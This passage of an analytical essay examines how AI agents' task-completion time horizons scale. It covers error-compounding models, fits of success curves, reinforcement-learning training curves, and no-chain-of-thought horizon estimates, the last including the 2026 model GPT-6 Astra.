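*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks like a tiny gain on such a test, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. The next doubling takes another quarter of a percentage point. A horizon can therefore grow exponentially while gains in accuracy per step shrink towards zero.

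Under the formula, tenfold growth in horizons each year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, requires cutting the error rate by a factor of ten every year. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the error rate falls in proportion to compute, horizons also grow only fourfold, doubling every six months. The faster rate would require something more, such as better algorithms, more inference compute, or a larger share of compute for the kind of training that reduces these errors.

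Correcting mistakes lengthens a model's horizon as much as avoiding them does. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. RL could plausibly lengthen horizons this way with little information, because a general habit of checking one's work applies at every step. DeepSeek's model learned to recheck its work during RL, which is consistent with this account.

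### Ord's half-life and the evidence for it

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same idea to METR's data, replacing steps with minutes of human work. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

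Under this model, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. In METR's data, it was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord also judged, without a formal test, that the exponential curve fitted the results of six AI models about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one.

Human results did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6% as the prediction for 12 hours, which understates the gap.) People may be better than AI models at recovering from mistakes, though combining results from people of different abilities could also explain the data.

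Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026, after another researcher refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

Here $S$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $h$ is again the 50% horizon. If $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, $S$ falls more slowly at long lengths, as it would if the failure rate declined during a task. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. $k$ changed little as AI models improved, so their longer horizons came from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

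The curves are constructed to agree at the horizon, but they differ greatly at task lengths far from it. The logistic column below uses $\beta = 1$, close to the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull with $k = 0.6$ | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| One-quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
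| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

The number of attempts needed for each success on a task beyond the horizon depends strongly on the choice of curve. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) assumes a constant failure rate and a five-hour half-life, so a 40-hour task needs 256 attempts for each success. With the other two curves, it would need about 11 or 9. RL on tasks well beyond a model's current horizon is therefore much less hopeless than the half-life model implies, although each reward would still provide only about half a bit of information and each attempt would take eight times as long as one on a five-hour task.

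The data don't establish which curve is best. Ord notes that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. A constant failure rate is a reasonable approximation near the 50% horizon, but a poor one for tasks several times longer.

### Do failure rates change during a task?

Success rates can fall more slowly than the half-life model predicts even if models don't become more reliable as they work, because tasks can have different half-lives. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have one of four hours. The average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. Someone who assumed that all tasks had the same half-life would extrapolate from the 45% and expect only 4% at four hours. They might then conclude that the failure rate had fallen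 during the tasks, even though it was constant within each one.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot rule out this explanation, which Ord raised in a footnote to the half-life essay. Repeated attempts at the same task provide a further clue. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the failure rate rises during a task, two successes at 30 minutes are more likely, because neither attempt includes the harder second half.

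In METR's data, Zhao found no sign that failure rates fall during a task. For the leading models on TH1.1, succeeding twice at a task was typically as likely as succeeding once at a task only about 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, because it appeared for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

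It also assumes that the beginning of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this by giving a small reasoning model chains of simple arithmetic with the same first 24 steps. The model got all 24 right in 87% of attempts when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the task continued to step 48. A second model also did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so a longer task can make even its early steps harder. That would also explain the pattern in METR's data, and we can't tell it apart from a failure rate that rises as the model works by looking only at pass-or-fail results for whole tasks.

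Sinha and colleagues measured step-by-step reliability directly, using a task that required almost no planning. Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but the best of those tested without reasoning, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its tasks by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

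The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as Sinha and colleagues inserted more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Larger models handled a long, error-free record better, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

Reasoning models trained with RL to think at every turn did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may train a model to complete the task rather than continue the pattern in its context. But the reasoning models also did not see their earlier chains of thought, and removing earlier history helped ordinary models too. The experiment therefore supports the idea that reasoning models can stop errors from multiplying, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to RL.

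### How much growth the two theories allow together

A rough calculation can combine the compute needed for each reward with the compounding of reliability. Suppose each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon and takes a fixed number of rewards from tasks as long as the current horizon. Each doubling then needs twice as much compute as the one before. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which use 1, 2 and 4 units of compute, or 7 in total. Going on to 16 hours brings the total to 15. Total compute roughly doubles whenever the horizon does, so horizons grow as fast as the total compute used for RL.

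If RL compute grew fourfold each year, task horizons would double every six months, which is slower than the recent pace but slightly faster than the seven-month trend. The extra compute needed for each reward would therefore, by itself, slow growth to about its old rate rather than stop it. Sustaining tenfold annual growth in task horizons would require RL compute to grow tenfold a year too, unless shorter tasks, partial credit or better algorithms reduced the number of compute-intensive rewards the model needed.

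The outlook is worse if each doubling of the horizon also takes more rewards than the last. It might, because a longer attempt has more steps, but the model still has only a single pass or fail from which to learn which decisions were good. If the number of rewards also doubled each time, each doubling of the horizon would take four times as much total compute, and fourfold annual growth in RL compute would double the horizon only once a year.

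## Training curves: what ten times more reinforcement-learning compute buys

On OpenAI's published training curves, ten times more RL compute improved a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. A training curve plots a model's test score against the compute spent on training it, so it measures what the theory above had to assume. Later studies suggest that better methods can make the curve steeper, but that a given model trained on a fixed set of problems eventually stops improving. Companies rarely publish such curves, and the published ones show test scores instead of time horizons.

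### OpenAI's two curves for o1

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Accuracy rises with RL compute in one chart and with inference compute in the other. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis that covers about a hundredfold increase. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, compares the slopes of the two curves.

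A hundred times more inference compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Since the RL slope is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many tenfold increases, four instead of two. On this estimate, it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference compute. (Using exactly 16.5 points, the figure would be about 4,300, but Ord rounds the ratio of the slopes to two.)

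More generally, multiplying RL compute by $R$ improves performance about as much as multiplying inference compute by $\sqrt{R}$, so a tenfold increase in RL compute roughly matches a 3.2-fold increase in inference compute.

RL also needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same improvement when progress is measured in odds instead of percentage points, which are harder to gain near 0% or 100%. Two tenfold increases in inference compute raised o1's odds of a right answer 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, so each multiplied the odds by four. Two tenfold increases in RL compute raised the odds from about 1:2 to 2:1, so each only doubled them.

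The RL slope comes only from OpenAI, but the inference slope is fairly typical. Ord found nearly the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, although some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a longer RL curve on another version of AIME. It covers a thousandfold increase in training compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% across both, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase, very close to the slope for o1.

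Ord also compared finished models. If the rule is right, a model trained with ten times as much RL compute should need about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

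Better pre-training probably doesn't explain these savings, because according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. But better RL methods and better problems to train on could have contributed, in which case the extra RL compute alone saved fewer tokens than the comparison suggests.

The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord had no figure for that model's RL compute. A threefold saving in tokens fits the rule if OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for GPT-5 as for o3, but we can't infer from the saving that it did.

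### The millionfold estimate

Ord's second estimate, which is much more speculative, is that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Each step between the numbered models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates, one from AI systems playing board games, equate 100 times more training compute with about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, so matching one of those steps would take six, or about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

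This calculation multiplies two uncertain exchange rates, and both affect the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall from 1,000,000 to about 32,000. The calculation also applies a slope measured on a mathematics test to all the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord calls the figure an educated guess, and the 10,000-to-100 rule does not depend on it.

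### How far the slope can be trusted

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it recommends caution about the 10,000-fold figure, partly because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. The later version of Ord's essay largely answers this point by including a copy of the charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms the hundredfold range. The slope does not depend on the absolute amounts of compute.

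The small number of data points is a more lasting problem. The o1 and o3 curves agree closely, but they are far from independent, because they come from the same company and the same kind of test, and the o3 chart includes o1's training.

Epoch AI's most important objection is that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. When RL was a small part of the cost of training, OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Companies have since developed better and more varied training tasks. Epoch AI also points to ScaleRL, a training method whose curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training. If OpenAI's slope doubled, ten times more RL compute would improve performance as much as ten times more inference compute, and the 10,000 in Ord's rule would become 100.

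I think this is a good reason not to use the rule for models trained in 2026. It's a weaker argument that RL will keep producing gains, because a steeper curve can also reach its ceiling sooner.

### Why the curve flattens

ScaleRL comes from the largest public study of RL training curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers fitted its average pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

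$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after RL compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. A larger $B$ makes the rise steeper.

With ScaleRL's standard settings, $A$ was 0.61, $B$ was 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours. The value of more compute then depends strongly on how far training has already gone:

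| RL compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 1% |
| One-third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 11% |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% |
| Three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 89% |
| Ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 99% |

Around the curve's midpoint, $C_{\text{mid}}$, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 11% to 89% of its possible gain. Past ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, another hundredfold increase would add only about 1% of the possible gain.

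OpenAI's curve, by contrast, rose steadily over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained it repeatedly on the same problems, while OpenAI could add problems, allow longer answers and improve its methods between o1 and o3. OpenAI's long straight line may therefore join several S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. If so, more compute alone would not have produced the same gains.

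### How well small runs predicted large ones

Khatri and colleagues' largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many, on older chips, for R1-Zero, the version of its reasoning model trained by RL alone. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of Khatri and colleagues' run closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

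These predictions started late in training. On the fitted curves, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours, and Scout had made 90% by 16,000, so the researchers mostly had to predict how a curve that was already bending would level off. This was still a real test, because when they fitted a power law, the usual curve for pre-training, to the same first half of the largest run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. The S-curve predicted 64.5%, and the pass rate leveled off near 65%.

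The study is good evidence that developers can predict the results of runs two or three times longer with the same method. Task horizons several years ahead depend on much larger increases in compute and on new methods, which these tests did not cover.

### Which changes raised the ceiling

Doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. At lower precision, the program that generates answers and the one that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities, which disrupts training. Changing the formula for weighting each update also raised the ceiling substantially. Changing how the trainer averages updates or rescales rewards mostly affected how much compute the model needed to reach the ceiling.

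Khatri and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the finished method. The ceilings now stayed within about 0.02 of one another, which was also the margin of error they estimated from repeated runs, and the main differences were in efficiency. Fixing a serious flaw can therefore raise the ceiling of a poor method, but once the method is good, further refinements mostly save compute. (The paper is inconsistent about one choice, the schedule for passing updates to the programs that generate answers. The main text finds similar ceilings, while an appendix argues that the choice does affect the ceiling.)

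Three larger changes raised the ceiling even with the good method:

| Training run | Ceiling $A$ | Steepness $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches, with 2,048 attempts per update | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both required more than four times as much compute to reach the halfway point. A company that judged them by a short run would have rejected them. Scout used a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute to surpass that model's final result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in smaller agents, which learned faster and levelled off higher as model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

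These results suggest how RL could keep raising time horizons after a given method stops improving. But longer answers and larger models cost more to run.

Gains from more compute may come more slowly in programming than in mathematics but continue over a wider range. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on both, $B$ was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. At those values, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain would take about 8.5 times more compute in mathematics and 56 times more in code. The programming problems were self-contained, had automatic tests, and were much simpler than agent tasks that take many steps.

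### Training curves published in 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) shows RL curves for a frontier model. Success on training problems rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, both for single attempts and for at least one success in 16. Accuracy on new problems also improves smoothly. However, the curves are plotted against steps rather than compute. If the model writes longer answers as training proceeds, later steps use more compute, and the curves would be flatter if plotted against compute.

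A training curve that looks straight over a limited range may still level off later. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs and could hardly tell the fits apart. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code bent towards a ceiling. Their predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning, even though they extrapolated only about twofold.

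Pre-training also affects how much a model gains from more RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models pre-trained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the software company Cursor describes giving three copies of a small coding model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, followed by the same RL run. The copies that predicted code better after the extra pre-training earned higher rewards after RL. A steeper RL curve in a newer model can therefore be partly due to better pre-training.

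Cursor's report also has the training curves for the tasks most like METR's. The company tests its coding agent, Composer 2, on requests from its own engineers' work. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts rose steadily throughout RL training. This is good evidence that RL helps with fairly long coding tasks, but the curves follow a single run, so they show little about what a run ten times larger would achieve.

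### Training for longer chains of reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how the amount of RL needed grows with the length of a problem. This is closer to a time horizon than a score on a fixed test. Each of their logic puzzles lists facts and rules, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and the model must find which of several conclusions follows. The researchers set the depth $D$, the number of successive deductions in the proof, and counted the training steps $T$ the model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The results closely followed a power law:

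$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

With only if-then rules, $\gamma$ was 1.05, so doubling the depth took about twice as many training steps. Adding "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to everyone raised $\gamma$ to 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as many steps. Ten times more training steps would allow proofs nine times as deep in the simplest logic, but only 2.4 times as deep in the richest.

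Compute probably grows faster than the number of training steps, because deeper proofs need longer answers. If answer length grew in proportion to depth, ten times more compute would allow proofs 3.1 times as deep in the simplest logic and 1.9 times as deep in the richest. Part of the difference may come from branching proofs. A rule with two premises can require a separate proof of each, so the total reasoning can grow faster than the depth.

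Wang and colleagues found that RL worked at every depth they tested, and that training on easier puzzles first made it considerably more efficient. An earlier study by Hilton and colleagues is also encouraging. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that longer tasks in that study multiplied the compute needed by a constant factor but did not change the exponent of the scaling law. Both studies used artificial tasks far simpler than software projects.

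### From a mathematics score to a time horizon

METR's logistic curve gives a rough way to convert gains on a training curve into a longer time horizon. The odds of success on a task of length $t$ are $(h/t)^\beta$, where $h$ is the horizon, so extra training that multiplies the odds on every task by $k$ multiplies the horizon by $k^{1/\beta}$. On OpenAI's AIME curves, ten times more RL compute doubles the odds. If it doubled the odds on every task, and $\beta = 1$, it would also double the horizon.

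The conversion roughly matches the growth in horizon across OpenAI's early reasoning models. If OpenAI used ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, and ten times more again for GPT-5, the horizon should have grown fourfold, and it actually grew 3.5-fold. But this agreement may be a coincidence. The horizon grew 2.8-fold from o1 to o3 and only 1.25-fold from o3 to GPT-5. In addition, the second increase in RL compute is Ord's inference, and METR did not hold the number of tokens fixed.

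Some evidence supports measuring progress in odds. Google DeepMind's Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to play two video games. They could predict Elo ratings, which depend on the odds that one agent outscores another, for runs with up to 100 times more compute, but they could not reliably predict average game scores at larger scales. A time horizon works somewhat like an Elo rating, with tasks of different lengths in place of opponents, so it may grow more regularly with compute than a percentage score does.

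The weakest assumption is that training improves the odds on every task by the same factor. If a model has no chance of completing a task, multiplying its odds leaves them at zero. Epoch AI notes that RL has enabled models to complete many METR tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute. Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of this on BoxNet, a planning test that their model rarely passed before RL. Training on mathematics raised the share of BoxNet problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics tests, however, RL raised the success rate on single attempts but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. A curve on AIME could therefore understate how much RL extends the horizon, especially if companies train directly on long software tasks.

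The estimates below all concern task length, but in different settings. The first two rows use the simple models from the theory section, and the rows for Wang and colleagues are based on the assumption that answers lengthen in proportion to depth.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth in task length from ten times more RL compute |
|---|---|
| Theory, if each doubling takes the same number of rewards | 10 times |
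| Theory, if each doubling takes twice as many rewards as the last | 3.2 times |
| Wang and colleagues, simplest logic | 3.1 times |
| Wang and colleagues, richest logic | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's AIME curves, converted through odds | 2 times |

If RL compute grew only fourfold a year, like total training compute, each tenfold increase would have to lengthen horizons 46-fold to sustain the recent pace, far more than any of these estimates. RL compute can grow faster than the total while its share is small, but the AIME conversion still leaves a very large gap. The longest horizon grew about 5.3-fold in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling for each tenfold increase, that would have taken about 250 times as much RL compute, or 16 times as much using the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval.

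The comparison is rough because the two models come from different companies, but the gap is too large for small errors in the slope to explain. Either RL on long software tasks yields much larger gains than these curves suggest, or much of the growth since mid-2025 came from better methods and training tasks, stronger pre-training, or more inference compute.

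## Comparing models with and without long reasoning

Early reasoning models owed most of their gains on mathematics and science tests to writing much more before they answered. The extra writing helped only because RL had taught them to use it. When models had to answer without written reasoning, their time horizons doubled only about once a year until spring 2026. This suggests that longer reasoning caused much of the faster growth seen when models could reason in writing. However, a model released in September 2026 made a large gain without written reasoning.

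### Measuring the RL boost

Comparing a reasoning model with the model its developer started from can separate the effect of RL training from that of longer reasoning. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its likely starting point, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The method plots each model's test score against the number of tokens it writes, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with different limits on its reasoning, so it provides several points, which lie close to a straight line. The older model provides a single point slightly below that line. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the RL boost, the improvement the reasoning model would show if it wrote the same number of tokens as the older one. The rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score,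 comes from longer reasoning.

On MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, the total improvement was 34 percentage points. The RL boost was 6 points, and the other 28 required up to 30 times as many tokens. Those 28 points amount to 19 for each tenfold increase in tokens, so the RL boost was worth about as much as doubling the tokens. The last column below shows the same conversion for all three tests.

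| Test | RL boost | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning | Increase in tokens that would match the RL boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 2 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | At least 4 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | 1.4 times |

### Why Epoch AI found an even split

Ord's data came from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning.

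Epoch AI expressed the gain from long reasoning as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. It fitted a curve relating test scores to pre-training compute across one company's models, and used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without long reasoning would need to match the reasoning model. The compute-equivalent gain is that estimate divided by the pre-training compute of the model from which the reasoning model was trained. On GPQA Diamond, for example, o1 did about as well as the curve predicts for a version of GPT-4o with nine times the pre-training compute.

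Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a long-reasoning mode, called extended thinking, that users can switch off. Epoch AI counted the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the mode off as the effect of training, and the further improvement with the mode on as the effect of longer reasoning. The two effects were about equal on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be the product of two gains of about 3.2-fold each.

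Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, which Epoch AI noted as a source of uncertainty. Ord's method attributes the gain from those tokens to longer reasoning rather than to training, and this explains most of the disagreement between his estimate and Epoch AI's. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, two to three times as many tokens correspond to a gain of 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training would raise training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%. Across the three tests, the same change would raise its average share from 21% to between about 40% and 50%, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The two estimates also use different units, which may account for the remaining difference.

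Ord's split is the better guide to running costs, because users pay for the extra tokens whether or not extended thinking is on. But both splits depend on how long the model is allowed to reason. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written only three times as much as its predecessor, longer reasoning would have accounted for about 60% of the gain on MATH level 5 instead of 82%.

### Limits of the comparison

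Anthropic has not said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI considers it plausible because Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord points out that if Anthropic also made other improvements, the true RL boost is even smaller. But the true boost could be larger if Anthropic had already used some RL with automatic checks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the baseline would then include the benefit of that training.

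Measuring progress in odds also changes how the gain splits between the RL boost and longer reasoning. On the mock AIME, the older model scored close to zero. If it scored 5%, the RL boost of 4 points would nearly double the odds of a right answer, and the next 45 points, from longer reasoning, would multiply them by about 12. The RL boost would then make up 20% of the gain on a logarithmic scale of odds, compared with 8% in percentage points. Ord tried S-shaped curves in place of the straight line and found that the RL boost was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

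A more serious limitation is that the split comes from a single pair of models at the start of the reasoning era. The roughly ninefold saving in tokens from o1 to GPT-5 is much larger than the RL boost on either mathematics test in Ord's comparison. Even if RL explains only part of it, that saving is a good reason not to assume that longer reasoning provided 80% or 90% of the gains in later models.

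All three tests also have answers that are easy to check. In Epoch AI's wider collection, reasoning led to essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks. For instance, models gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

The split also does not show how much of the improvement RL caused. Working that out would also require knowing how well the older model would do if it wrote 30 times as much. It would probably gain much less than 28 points, because RL taught Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use such long reasoning productively. Most of the 28 points therefore seem to need both RL and longer reasoning, but Ord assigns all 28 to longer reasoning. This makes sense for identifying what users must keep paying for, but it does not show that RL caused only 18% of the improvement.

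The problem is worse for the METR tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute. On such a task, the old and new models might both fail when limited to a few tokens, so the measured RL boost would be zero. If the new model then succeeds with more tokens, the whole success would count as a gain from longer reasoning under Ord's method, even though no amount of reasoning had helped the old model.

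### Time horizons without written reasoning

Another approach is to remove written reasoning completely and measure how fast models still improve. Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and its partners. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) The questions came from 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Prompts and output limits forced each model to answer without reasoning first.

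The researchers then fitted METR's logistic curve to the results. They had measured human times for some questions, ran small trials for others, and relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning. Across all the models, this horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, needed to solve each question. On that scale, the doubling time was 437 days. Growth remained slow when they removed any single model or used only questions with measured human times.

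A doubling time of 373 days means roughly twofold growth a year, compared with about tenfold on METR's tasks. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, METR's longest measured horizon doubled about 7.5 times, whereas at the 373-day rate it would have doubled only 2.8 times. If the two scales are comparable, the other 4.7 doublings came from abilities that appear only when models can reason in writing or act over many steps. Ward and colleagues likewise conclude that most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

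This is evidence that better pre-training isn't the main cause of the faster growth, because a much stronger pre-trained model should also give better answers without long reasoning. It doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of inference compute, since long reasoning needs both.

The evidence is only moderately strong. The confidence interval includes METR's old doubling time of 212 days, and most of the questions are much shorter than METR's longest software tasks. Models trained to reason first may also underperform when they have to answer at once. If so, the study underestimates recent models in particular, and their horizons without written reasoning have grown faster than a doubling time of 373 days implies.

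### GPT-6 Astra breaks the slow trend

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better without written reasoning than the earlier trend predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up that uses most of the same benchmarks, puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Extrapolating the earlier trend gave only about seven minutes by 2028. Even a 15-minute horizon would be a fivefold increase over GPT-5.5's in about five months.

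The exact figure depends heavily on assumptions, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. With so few questions hard enough for Astra to fail, the logistic curve for the short-answer questions gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave about nine minutes.

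Raw scores are clearer evidence of a large improvement. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. On ARC-AGI-1's visual puzzles, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 28% to 92%.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

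Prior exposure probably does not explain the whole jump, because Astra also did much better on newly written questions. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of which require a model to combine several facts, and gave each to both models at least 20 times. In one, the model must recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol did 30% of the time.

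Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when it first had to work out from a clue about capitals on the Danube that the city was Belgrade, and to 20% when the clue started from Albert Einstein's birthplace. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. A 30-minute horizon in competition mathematics therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of reasoning.

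Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes each token through the same layers more than once. Looping could have caused Astra's jump, and it would also make it harder to separate the effects of RL from those of inference compute. Raschka, who writes about language-model design, explains that looping adds calculation for every token without adding parameters to those layers. The news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses the technique, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Raschka thinks Astra probably does use it but owes most of its improvement to better training methods and data.

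Extra computation can help Astra even when it writes no reasoning. In the follow-up study, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to 89%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the model more tokens to compute over.

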